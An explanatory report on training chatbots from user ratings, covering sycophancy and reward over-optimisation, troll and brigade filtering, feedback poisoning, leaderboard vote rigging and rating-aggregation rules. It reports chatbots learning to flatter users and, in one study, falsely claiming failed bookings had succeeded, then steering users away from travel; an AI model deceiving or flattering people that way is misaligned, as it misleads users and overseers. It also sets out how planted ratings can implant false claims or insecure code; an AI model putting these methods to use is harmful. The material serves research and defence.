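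Lowering the weight on a reward doesn't necessarily remove the habits a model learned from it. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted every emoji from answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis could no longer affect the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on. If a company trains one version of a chatbot on ratings and then stops using them, the next version could still pick up the old habits from stored conversations unless the company cleans that data.

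### Choosing a small weight

Giving user ratings a small weight is the easiest option to apply. The developer trains several versions with different weights and picks the best compromise. Han and colleagues did this and found it effective in practice at limiting over-optimisation.

The weakness is that every prompt has its own tipping point. In the business-plan example, a weight of 0.1 is well below the tipping point of 0.21. But if the agreeable answer had scored 0.9 for helpfulness instead of 0.7, the tipping point would have been 0.07, and the same weight would make the model give the agreeable answer 65% of the time. A small weight keeps users' tastes from favoring a poor answer over a good one, but not from favoring a slightly worse one. That is reasonable when the difference really is slight, but bad if the helpfulness score has missed something important, which can happen because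 annotators can be flattered too.

A developer can also subtract a penalty for agreement itself. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the chatbot more sycophantic than it was at the start:

penalty = β × log(M₁/M₀), or zero if that is negative

If the user in the example wrongly believes the plan is sound, and liking has a weight of 0.3, the penalty is 0.09, which brings the two answers back to even odds. The penalty applies only when the user is mistaken, so it doesn't discourage justified agreement. But it requires a detector to identify when the user is mistaken and whether the answer agrees, and if the detector is imperfect, the chatbot can learn to exploit its errors. Shapira and colleagues prove that their correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't test it. They cite earlier experiments in which a simpler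 penalty of this kind reduced flattery.

### Requiring helpfulness to stay high

Instead of trading helpfulness against liking at a fixed rate, a developer can set a minimum. Training then seeks the policy that maximises

average liking − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), provided that average helpfulness is at least h

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the best-known method of this type, Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness while keeping a separate score for harm below a limit. The usual way to enforce a limit is to give the constrained score a weight that changes during training. If the constraint were to keep helpfulness at or above h, the weight on helpfulness would rise whenever helpfulness fell below h and decrease when it was above h.

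In the business-plan example, average helpfulness is 1.0 minus 0.3 times the share of agreeable answers. Requiring an average of at least 0.95 therefore allows at most one agreeable answer in six. That limit stays the same if the developer rescales the liking score or misjudges β, which is an advantage over a fixed weight.

Choosing the minimum is still a matter of judgement. In a simulation, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) required the new policy to close 70% of the gap in helpfulness reward between the starting policy and a greedy one. A threshold like this depends on the reward model's scores, so meeting it doesn't prove that the answers are helpful.

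An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If 98% of users get answers worth 1.0 and 2% get answers worth 0, average helpfulness is 0.98, well above the minimum. Williams and colleagues saw this pattern when a small group of simulated users rewarded harmful advice. A stricter rule would count liking for an answer only if that answer passes a helpfulness test. Han and colleagues suggest something close to this as a remedy for the goodbyes, but left it for future work. A helpfulness model should accept "bye" when the user is leaving and reject it when the user has just said hello.

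A rule for individual answers can still miss subtler faults. In another of Williams and colleagues' tests, the chatbot tried to book travel for simulated users, but the booking tool failed. The users gave bad ratings when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful answers from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, and the second model often missed those answers.

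Developers can also directly limit how much training optimizes for liking. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a 2023 method that first trains several chatbots without restraint to find the reward level beyond which a trusted measure of quality begins to fall for each one. The real training run then stops increasing the reward at the lowest of these levels. Meta's 65% limit is a rougher version of the same idea. The method requires several extra training runs and works only if the developer has a trustworthy measure of quality.

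### Using ratings only to select training examples

When predicted thumbs-ups only help to rank candidate answers for fine-tuning, as in Nie and colleagues' current method, people can inspect the chosen examples before training starts. Meta compares the accepted answers with the rejected ones to check whether answers are being chosen for their length, emojis or stock phrases.

Selection also limits how much one round of training can change the chatbot. If the chatbot writes N candidates and keeps the best, no answer can become more than N times as likely as before. Suppose 10% of its answers are flattering, and the ranking always puts those first. With four candidates, 34% of the selected examples will be flattering, because that is the chance that at least one candidate is (1 − 0.9⁴).

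The protection disappears if the developer repeats the process. A chatbot that imitates those examples perfectly will flatter 34% of the time, so the second round's examples will be 81% flattering and the third's more than 99%. Han and colleagues used repeated selection from four candidates, and their chatbot still learned to say goodbye. Selection alone would only slow the problem down. Meta's current approach to its characters is safer, probably because it combines selection with other scores in the ranking and a limit on win rates.

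### Using ratings only for evaluation

The most cautious choice is to keep ratings out of training and use them only to judge the finished chatbot. Han and colleagues used their heart-predicting model to score ten versions of Meta's assistant, none of which had trained on hearts, on their answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average predicted scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when each version went live. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.8 to 0.99, but even 0.8 would help spot a version that users will dislike.

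The chatbot never trains on the score, so it can't learn tricks that raise it. But the company gives up whatever the chatbot could have learned from the ratings about its users' needs. That loss seems small for hearts, since they mainly capture tone. It could be larger for written complaints.

Han and colleagues recommend using the score to block releases, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Using it to choose the best version is riskier, because picking the top scorer among many selects for users' tastes, as can happen on LMArena. A company can avoid most of this problem by using the score only to reject versions that users would like clearly less than the current one, then choosing among the rest on other grounds.

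## Filtering out trolls, coordinated voting and planted feedback

Giving user ratings a small weight limits the damage from sincere ratings that reward the wrong things. It protects less against dishonest ratings, because the people who submit them can aim them all at one target. The best defence depends on who those people are.

Careless raters press buttons more or less at random. Suppose 52% of users approve of answer A and 50% approve of answer B. If 5% of the ratings are random, A's lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.9. But if 5% of the ratings instead come from people who always mark A down and B up, A falls to 49.4% and B rises to 52.5%.

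In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) analysed 57,477 real votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena. Reversing three carefully chosen votes changed which model came first, while making up to 30 changes at random barely affected the overall ranking.

A lone troll gives false ratings on purpose from one account. A brigade is a group of real people who do this together, and one person with many accounts can imitate a brigade.

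| Source of bad ratings | Defence that fits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Careless rater | Collect more ratings and drop likely mistakes | An honest minority opinion can look like a mistake |
| Lone troll | Check the account's whole record and cap its influence | The troll may rate honestly most of the time |
| Brigade of real people | Ask randomly chosen users for ratings, and look for sudden shifts | Many people may sincerely share an opinion |
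| One person with many accounts | Make accounts costly and look for ones that behave alike | Attackers can buy accounts and vary their behaviour |

### Judging the rater as well as the rating

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested several filters on a model learning to recognise offensive messages. Simulated users supplied 200 training labels, about ten each. "Helpers" labelled every message correctly, while ordinary "trolls" gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

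To find false labels, the researchers repeatedly trained a model on part of the data and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the rest. One filter removed each label that disagreed with the prediction. Another removed all the labels from any user whose labels disagreed too often. A combined filter removed the worst users and then the suspicious labels from everyone else. The table shows the final model's error rate.

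| Filter | Helpers only | Half helpers, half trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% |
| Remove exactly the false labels | 4% | 8% |

A user's record is therefore useful, but mainly when combined with a check on each rating. Removing whole users did worse than removing single labels, partly because it also threw away the trolls' correct labels. The combined filter caught 83% of the false labels, but nearly half of the labels it removed were correct. A gentler method, which scored each label partly by the same user's other labels, brought the error to 15% with trolls and kept it at 4% without them.

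All of these filters failed against "gaslight" trolls, who submitted only offensive messages that were hard to recognise and marked them all safe. The error was 21% without a filter and 28% with the combined filter. The training data had no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the model had little basis for labelling them differently. A careful attacker could exploit the same weakness by choosing a subject that few other people rate.

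Results from a real product were more modest. Xu and colleagues estimated that about 30% of BlenderBot 3 users were abusive or tried to trick it, but much of their feedback seemed genuine. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages liked in these hostile conversations, compared with 92% of those liked in ordinary ones. Someone who insults a chatbot may still rate it honestly, so abusive language alone is a poor reason to discard a person's ratings.

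Removing suspicious users raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on user ratings of BlenderBot 3 from 80.7% to 82.0%. A model trained on about a quarter as many labels from crowdworkers reached 88.8%. The comparison favours the second model, because crowdworkers also supplied the test answers. Still, the results suggest that trolls caused only a small part of the gap between users and crowdworkers.

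Shuster and colleagues also chose to retrain BlenderBot 3 in large batches instead of updating it during conversations. This slows learning, but it gives a company time to inspect ratings before they affect the chatbot.

### When trolls outnumber honest raters

A filter that relies on the general pattern of the data can fail if most of the data is false. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposes using *latent class analysis*, a statistical method that infers the true labels from several people's ratings of the same items. The method doesn't require any information about the items' content.

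The method assumes that every item belongs to one of two hidden groups, which we can call good and bad. Each rater has a fixed chance of giving a thumbs-up to a good item and another fixed chance of giving one to a bad item. Once the method has estimated these chances, it calculates

P(good given the ratings) = gG / (gG + (1 − g)B)

Here g is the share of all items that are good. G is the chance of seeing exactly these ratings if the item is good, and B is the chance if it is bad. Each is the product of the individual raters' chances of giving the ratings they gave.

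Suppose 70% of items are good. An honest rater is right 95% of the time, while two trolls are wrong 95% of the time. The honest rater gives an item a thumbs-down and both trolls give it a thumbs-up. A majority vote would call the item good. But these ratings would be very unlikely for a good item, since all three people would have to depart from their habits:

- good: 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00009
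- bad: 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.257

The item is almost certainly bad. Consistent trolls are as informative as honest raters, because the method can reverse what they say.

The method works without a list of known trolls. It starts with a guess about the raters' habits and uses it to estimate which group each item probably belongs to. It then uses those groups to improve its estimates of the habits, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much.

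However, we can't tell from the ratings which of the two groups is good, because the model would fit the ratings equally well if we swapped "good" with "bad" and "honest" with "troll". Ilagan assumes that the larger group is good, reasoning that a decent chatbot should produce safe answers more than half the time.

Ilagan tested the method with 50 simulated users, five of whom labelled each of 200 messages. Even when 90% of the users were trolls, the method recovered the true labels accurately if the trolls were wrong 95% of the time, because it could reverse their answers. It did badly if the trolls answered at random, and was sometimes worse than a majority vote. Random answers give no information about the true label, and when 90% of users are trolls, about 58% of messages have no honest rater among their five.

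This makes latent class analysis promising against a crude brigade, but it doesn't suit private chats well. Normally only one person sees each answer, so a company would have to show users' conversations to strangers to collect the extra ratings. Ilagan's design also used about five times as many labels per user as the filters Ju and colleagues tested.

Another weakness is that the method assumes each rater's habits are fixed. Suppose five accounts rate honestly on 19 subjects out of 20 and lie about the last. The method estimates that each account is about 95% reliable, so when all five approve of a false claim on the last subject, it gives the claim a very high probability of being good.

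### Planting a behaviour through ratings

*Feedback poisoning* means giving ratings to plant a behaviour in a model that will be trained on them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study led from MIT, tested whether a single ordinary user could do this. The simulated attacker could only write messages and rate the model's answers. An attacker can still introduce a false claim in a message, then reward the model for repeating it.

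The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which came from the attacker. They then gave it multiple-choice questions without showing it any of the attacker's messages. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5% before training. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that relied on such tests could miss the problem.

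The number of planted ratings mattered more than their share of the data. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 planted examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They suggest this is probably because the planted examples all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects and don't counteract the shift. They cite Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, for the same pattern in poisoned training data more generally.

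The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them planted, it went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them planted, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time. A multiple-choice question shows the model the false claim, but real users usually ask open questions, so the headline figures overstate the risk of planted facts.

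In a more worrying attack, the attacker rewarded programs that left out a standard security check. 200 planted examples were enough to make the model leave it out of 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. The model could already write code with or without the check, so training only had to make the insecure version more likely.

Training with DPO produced much smaller effects, about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues used small models, tested no defences and didn't attack a commercial product. In their dilution test, they diluted the planted examples by at most 100 to 1, while a large company might have millions of ordinary ratings. Their results show that such an attack is possible in principle, but don't show how many ratings it would take to change a large chatbot trained through a reward model.

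### Manipulating votes on public leaderboards

Most research on organised manipulation concerns public leaderboards, because researchers can add simulated dishonest votes to published records of real votes. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until the user has voted, so an attacker who wants to promote one model must first recognise its answers.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that a simple program could identify which model wrote an answer from its words, with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models tested. They then simulated an attack with about 1.7 million past votes. Moving a model from fifth place to first took about 3,100 dishonest votes, but casting them required about 206,000 prompts because the model appeared in only a small share of contests. Models near the bottom had received fewer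 votes and were easier to move.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can raise a model's rank more efficiently by also voting in contests between other models. This works because the Bradley-Terry model estimates all the scores together. If a rival loses to a third model, for example, the rival's score falls. With 20,000 dishonest votes, this raised the chosen model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in that model's contests. These figures assume that the attacker always knows which models are competing. Under more realistic conditions on a smaller leaderboard, the gains were about three to five places.

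Better recognition has since made such attacks easier. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) trained a language model to recognise a chosen model's answers, which reduced the number of interactions a simulated attack needed by about 19% compared with earlier recognition methods. Voting against competitors as well reduced it by about 70%. Hiding the models' names still prevents ordinary bias, but it is a weak defence against a determined attacker.

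Rankings are especially easy to manipulate when the top models are nearly tied. In the votes that Oyarhoseini and colleagues studied, adding nine well-chosen votes was enough to replace the top model. On several other leaderboards, adding 5% more votes wasn't enough. When they required the new leader's advantage to exceed the margin of error, an attack needed about 13 times as many changes on average. A site can therefore protect itself to some extent by reporting near-ties as ties, though readers may find this less satisfying.

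### How well the leaderboard defences worked

Min and colleagues tested three defences. Suspending accounts that cast the same vote many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from a crude attack, but attackers can avoid this by varying their votes. A statistical comparison with normal voting caught more sophisticated attacks, but when the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack kept more than 85% of its effect.

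An attacker with several accounts can also spread suspicious votes across them, so Min and colleagues tried filtering individual votes. They discarded any vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning, based on the existing scores. The attacker's chosen model still rose six or seven places. The filter also seriously distorts the results of honest voting. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, the filter deletes the other 25% of votes, and the stronger model appears to win every time.

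Chatbot Arena's own test for unusual users has a similar problem. The version described in *SciArena* (2025), a site for scientific questions that uses the same method, compares each vote with earlier votes in the same situation. If p is the share of earlier votes that were at least as high, the user's total is

M = −2 × (log p₁ + log p₂ + …)

The site flags a user whose M passes a threshold that rises with the number of votes. Each choice that only 10% of earlier voters made adds 4.6 to M. If the site sets the test's false-alarm rate at 10%, the threshold is 15.0 after three votes and 18.2 after four. Someone whose first four votes are all such choices reaches 18.4, so the test could flag an honest person with unusual tastes.

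Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, tried the test on 25 users who had sent repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 normal ones. At the 10% setting, it caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one of the second. Their reported "true positive" rate of about 90% is the share of flagged users who came from the first group, and it depends on the two groups being the same size. If only 1% of 10,000 users were abusive, the test would, at the same detection rates, flag 52 abusive users and 396 innocent ones. The sample is too small to give reliable rates, but when abuse is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real detections.

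### Whether anyone has attacked a chatbot's ratings

None of this research documents a real, organised attack on the ratings used to train a commercial chatbot. Huang and colleagues report that, as of January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempts to manipulate their leaderboard.

In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of its launch, after users got it to post offensive messages through what they wrote to it, not through ratings. In a small test described in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) sent 100 automated queries to the live Chatbot Arena site and got past both of its bot checks. *3D Arena* (2025), a site where people vote on AI-generated 3D models, flagged 31 of its 8,096 accounts for unusual voting, though statistics alone can't show whether those people were dishonest.

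The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring. Companies rarely publish their training ratings, so outsiders can't look for attacks, and the ratings in a successful attack would look normal.

### What the defences cost

Identity checks and limits per account work by making an attack more expensive. Huang and colleagues put the cost at

(number of actions ÷ limit per account, rounded up) × cost of an account + number of actions × cost per action + cost of recognising the models

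Without defences, an attack on Chatbot Arena would cost an estimated $440, nearly all of it for building the recognition program. If a site allows 100 prompts per account and each account costs $10, the attack that needed 206,000 prompts would require 2,060 accounts, costing $20,600.

The same measures protect training data less well. An attacker rating a company's own product doesn't need to recognise anonymous models, and the MIT experiment used only 200 planted ratings. If the company counted at most five ratings per account, 200 ratings would take 40 accounts, or $400 at the same price. Changing a real chatbot may take far more planted ratings, but a company shouldn't assume that the price of accounts alone will deter someone who would profit from the change.

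Limits per account are still worth having because they have few downsides for the company. They discard some data from enthusiastic honest raters, but reward models seem to benefit from having more raters anyway. The limit shouldn't be too strict, though. Huang and colleagues suggest the median amount of use, which would restrict nearly half of honest users if it applied to their conversations. They would be much less likely to notice a limit on how many of their ratings count in training.

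Identity checks burden users more. Signing in is easy for someone who already has an account, but people may behave differently when they are no longer anonymous, and some will leave. These checks do nothing against a brigade, whose members are all real people. Puzzles that test whether a user is human can slow automated attacks, but they interrupt everyone, and Zhao and colleagues' program got past them.

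Huang and colleagues also proposed ignoring votes on repeated prompts, which would force the attacker to retrain the recognition program for every new prompt. They estimated that this would cost about $2.20 per prompt, or roughly $450,000 for the attack above. But Min and colleagues' program worked on prompts it hadn't seen, so an attacker could avoid most of that expense.

Looking for accounts that vote together is the most direct way to find one person with many accounts, but it is difficult because unrelated people can also vote alike by chance. Suppose two unrelated people agree on 60% of items. The chance that they agree on 20 items in a row is about 1 in 27,000. But a million users form about 500 billion pairs, so if every pair had rated the same 20 items, about 18 million pairs would match by chance. People in private chats also rarely rate the same items, so a company would have to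 compare the timing of ratings, the wording of messages or the devices people used, which means collecting and keeping more personal data. Fans of a sports team who all dislike the same answer might also be mistaken for coordinated voters.

Trust weights give more influence to raters with good records, such as those who agree with experts on a set of test answers. This helps with careless raters and persistent trolls. But new users start with little influence, honest people with unusual views may lose theirs, and a patient attacker can earn trust before abusing it. Rules that resist extreme ratings, such as medians, limit a small group's influence without requiring anyone to decide which raters are trustworthy. A coordinated group that can pose as several opposing groups may fool even the system behind Community Notes.

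Solicited ratings are a better defence against brigades than volunteered ones, because attackers can't choose when the company asks them. Suppose attackers account for 0.1% of all conversations and rate whenever they can. If other users volunteer ratings for 1% of their conversations, attackers supply about 9% of all ratings. If the company instead asks for ratings after randomly chosen conversations and 5% of other users reply, the attackers' share falls to about 2%.

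The number of planted ratings falls too. If the company asks for a rating after one conversation in 1,000, an attacker has to hold about 100,000 conversations to plant 100. However, the company also receives far fewer honest ratings and loses the spontaneous complaints of people who have just noticed a serious fault. It could keep collecting those complaints to find faults, but train only on the ratings it asked for.

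A company can also leave out conversations in which the user dictated the answer. In the MIT experiment, the attacker's messages supplied the content that the model learned to repeat, so a filter could look for answers that mostly copy claims or code from the user. But people who ask a chatbot to translate a letter or correct their grammar also get their own content back, and a simple filter would discard their ratings too. An attacker might also evade the filter by getting the model to rephrase the claim. Hillel and colleagues didn't test such a filter, so we don't know how many planted ratings it would catch.

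## Choosing a rule for combining ratings that disagree

Even honest, careful users disagree about which answers are good. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure for turning many people's ratings into one score or ranking. Two reasonable rules can lead to opposite choices from the same ratings. Developers can adopt a rule without noticing, because it is built into the formula they use to train their reward model.

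Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether to leave their jobs and start a business. An agreeable answer encourages them, and a candid one sets out the risks. Sixty of the people have savings, and the agreeable answer is worth 1 unit more to them than the candid one. The other forty can't afford to fail, and the agreeable answer is worth 5 units less to them than the candid one. Assume for now that they all know what each answer is worth to them and rate honestly.

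| Rule | Choice | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean: average the gains and losses | Candid (the agreeable answer averages −1.4) | Who bears the losses |
| Majority: count who prefers each answer | Agreeable (60 to 40) | How much anyone gains or loses |
| Bradley-Terry: turn win rates into scores | Agreeable (ahead by 0.41) | How much anyone gains or loses |
| Borda count: average the win rates against all rivals | Agreeable (60% to 40%) | How much anyone gains or loses |
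| Median: take the middle person's value | Agreeable (+1) | Everyone far from the middle |
| Worst-off group: make the lowest result as high as possible | Candid (0 instead of −5) | How many people gain, and how much |
| Separate models: give each group its own choice | Both | Effects on anyone else |

The mean reflects how much people gain or lose, but not how the losses are spread among them. It would still be −1.4 if 99 people gained 1 and one person lost 239. It also requires ratings that record amounts on a scale that means the same to everyone, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't do. If each person presses thumbs-up only for whichever of the two answers is better for them, the agreeable one gets 60% approval and the candid one 40%, so averaging the thumbs gives the same result as a majority vote.

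### What Bradley-Terry training does with a divided public

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all raters share one set of scores and treats their disagreement as noise. If 60% of raters prefer an agreeable answer and 40% prefer the alternative, the model gives the agreeable answer a score about 0.41 higher, which is log(60/40), however much the 40% would lose by getting that answer. With a weak KL penalty, training on these scores would make the chatbot give the agreeable answer nearly every time.

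With more than two answers, the result is no longer a simple majority vote. Add a tactful answer, which encourages people but advises them to save first, and suppose everyone values it 0.5 above the candid one. The sixty now rank the answers agreeable, tactful, candid, and the forty rank them tactful, candid, agreeable. An answer's *Borda count* is the share of people who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all its rivals:

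- agreeable: 60% against tactful and 60% against candid, an average of 60%
- tactful: 40% against agreeable and 100% against candid, an average of 70%
- candid: 40% against agreeable and 0% against tactful, an average of 20%

The tactful answer wins, although 60 of the 100 people prefer the agreeable one. In this case the Borda count also picks the answer with the highest mean value.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard Bradley-Terry training on a mixed population ranks answers by their Borda counts, or average win rates against the other answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain why in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The loss is lowest when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted average, so an answer with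 a higher observed average must end up with a higher score. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

The Borda count can still fail a minority badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training on their choices teaches it to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a little time, but poorer students may lose their chance of college. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by mean value from such comparisons. Bradley-Terry training does recover it if people's values vary around the average in the same way for every answer, but the grant example doesn't meet that condition because a few people need the grant far more than the rest.

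Another weakness is that an answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. Without the candid answer, which nobody ranks first, the agreeable answer would beat the tactful one 60 to 40. Near-copies can also change the winner. If the comparisons include four versions of the agreeable answer, and people choose evenly between them, each version averages 54% and the tactful answer drops to 52%. A chatbot writes many variants of the answers it already tends to give, so its existing tendencies can determine which answer wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but the developer has to decide how to measure similarity.

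Many developers clean the data before training by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. The agreeable answer wins both of its contests, so it would rank above the tactful one.

### Basic fairness axioms

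Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, judges rules by minimum standards called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, examined two in particular:

- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to express that ranking, the rule produces it.

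They proved that Bradley-Terry training can violate both axioms when the reward model is linear, meaning that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. The Borda count never violates the first axiom, but the proof that training follows the Borda count relies on every answer being able to have its own score. A real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it relies on features that many answers share.

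A reward model can give a lower score to an answer that everyone prefers, as in this small example adapted from a proof by Ge and colleagues. Answer A has 2 points of agreement and 1 of accuracy, B has 1 of each, and C has none of either. Sixty people give agreement a weight of 1 and forty give it −1, while all of them give accuracy a weight of 0.5. The sixty rank the answers A, B, C, and the forty rank them C, B, A. The Bradley-Terry weights that best fit these rankings are about 0.27 for agreement and exactly zero for accuracy, even though everyone values accuracy. If one new answer has 1 more point of accuracy than another but 0.2 points less agreement, all 100 people would prefer it, but the reward model scores it lower. Ge and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen even between answers in the training data.

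They also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It orders answers by the majority contests they win, as far as a linear model can express that order, and never reverses a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) achieves the same goal with linear programming, a standard method for finding values that satisfy a set of inequalities. Its second version also guarantees first place to any answer that beats every other by majority vote. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies the same two axioms for rules that minimise a loss, as ordinary reward-model training does.

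The proofs show that violations are possible but not how common they are. A rule that passes both tests might still not help the forty. Majorities prefer the agreeable answer to the tactful one and the tactful one to the candid one, so a rule that satisfies pairwise majority consistency must rank the agreeable answer first.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much benefit can be lost by not knowing how strongly people feel. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any policy could provide to the average benefit of the policy the method produces. They put everyone's benefits on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumed a person picks the better of two answers with probability σ(c × difference in benefit). The larger c is, the more consistently people choose the better answer.

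Inconsistent choices are useful because people who care little make more of them. Dividing the values in the business example by 5 fits them to the scale. The agreeable answer is then worth 0.2 to the sixty and 0 to the forty, and the candid one is worth 0 to the sixty and 1 to the forty. With c = 5, the sixty choose the agreeable answer 73% of the time and the forty choose the candid one 99% of the time, so the candid answer wins 56% of all comparisons. With c = 10, the sixty choose more consistently and the agreeable answer wins 53%. A rule that picks the agreeable answer provides an average benefit of 0.12, while the candid answer would provide 0.40, or 3.3 times as much.

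If each person supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

when there are many possible answers. This limit is about 2.5 for c = 5 and 5 for c = 10. To prove it, Gölz and colleagues describe a small group that gets a benefit of 1 from one special answer and a large group that slightly prefers every other answer. They choose the sizes of the groups so that every answer wins exactly half its comparisons. The special answer is then far better on average, but nothing in the data identifies it.

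For large c, the Borda count's worst case is at least twice as bad as this limit. With ordinary training under a KL constraint, the distortion can grow exponentially in c. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model hardly ever writes. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the rare comparisons between the other answers, and the constraint then forces the policy to choose among those other answers.

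*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee. It finds a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, instead of giving each answer a score. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it uses several answers. But if one answer beats all the others, it gives that answer every time (without a KL penalty). With c = 10, it would therefore always choose the agreeable answer in the business example. That choice loses by a factor of 3.3, which the guarantee allows because its worst-case limit is 5.

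Collecting more ratings from each person may help more than changing the rule for combining them. Halpern and colleagues point out that with only one comparison per person, you can't tell a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types of people in the population, under certain assumptions about their preferences. To use this result, a company has to keep each user's ratings linked instead of pooling them anonymously.

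### Medians and organised voting

Suppose 100 honest raters score an answer between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and then ten brigaders each give it a 1. The mean rises to 60/110, or about 0.545. The median moves from halfway between the 50th and 51st honest ratings to halfway between the 55th and 56th. Ten brigaders can move it at most five places in the ordering, whatever scores they give.

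How much the median changes when it shifts five places depends on how the honest ratings are spread. If half of them lie evenly between 0.48 and 0.52, it moves by about 0.004. If they are all evenly spaced from 0 to 1, it moves by 0.05, slightly more than the mean. With thumbs, the median is a majority vote, so a single brigader can tip a 50–50 split. The median's main advantage is against extreme numbers. If the brigaders could enter 100 instead of 1, the mean would jump to 9.5, while the median would still move only five places. A product that accepts only thumbs already has much of this protection.

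*Tournesol* (2021) introduced a public platform on which volunteers judge videos, with the aim of building a secure database of reliable human judgements for recommending content. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) developed a modified median for this kind of problem, in which many people each rate only a few items. The score is the value of z that minimises

z²/(2L) + the sum of |z − rating| over all raters

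The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The first term pulls the score towards zero, and the constant L controls how strongly. Unless the score equals somebody's rating, it is L × (number of ratings above it − number of ratings below it). One more rater can therefore move the score by at most L. With L = 0.01, ten coordinated attackers can shift it by at most 0.1.

However, this rule gives low scores to good items that have few ratings. With L = 0.01, three raters can't raise an item's score above 0.03, however much they like it. Like the median, the rule also doesn't account for the size of a loss. In the business example, the agreeable answer scores 0.01 × (60 − 40) = 0.2, so it still ranks above the candid one, which scores 0.

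Tournesol has used a fuller scoring system since September 2023. According to *Solidago* (2022, since updated), more than 10,000 active users have supplied over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 YouTube videos. Each video appears in only about 11 comparisons on average, so protection against small groups matters. The deployment shows that robust voting can run at this scale. The evidence that the scores are good is weaker, because it rests on praise from several active users and the team did no systematic survey.

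### When lying pays

Brigading is an extreme form of strategic rating. In the Borda contest, the tactful answer beat the agreeable one 70% to 60%. If 21 of the sixty falsely rank the tactful answer last, its average drops to 59.5% and the agreeable answer wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their rankings like this in ordinary training. Most people chatting privately don't know which answers their ratings will affect, so the danger comes mainly from organised groups and raters with a stake in the result.

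The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that no voting rule can fully remove the incentive to submit a false ranking, unless one particular person's ranking always decides the winner. The theorem applies to rules that turn people's rankings into one winner without using chance, when at least three answers can win and people may hold any ranking.

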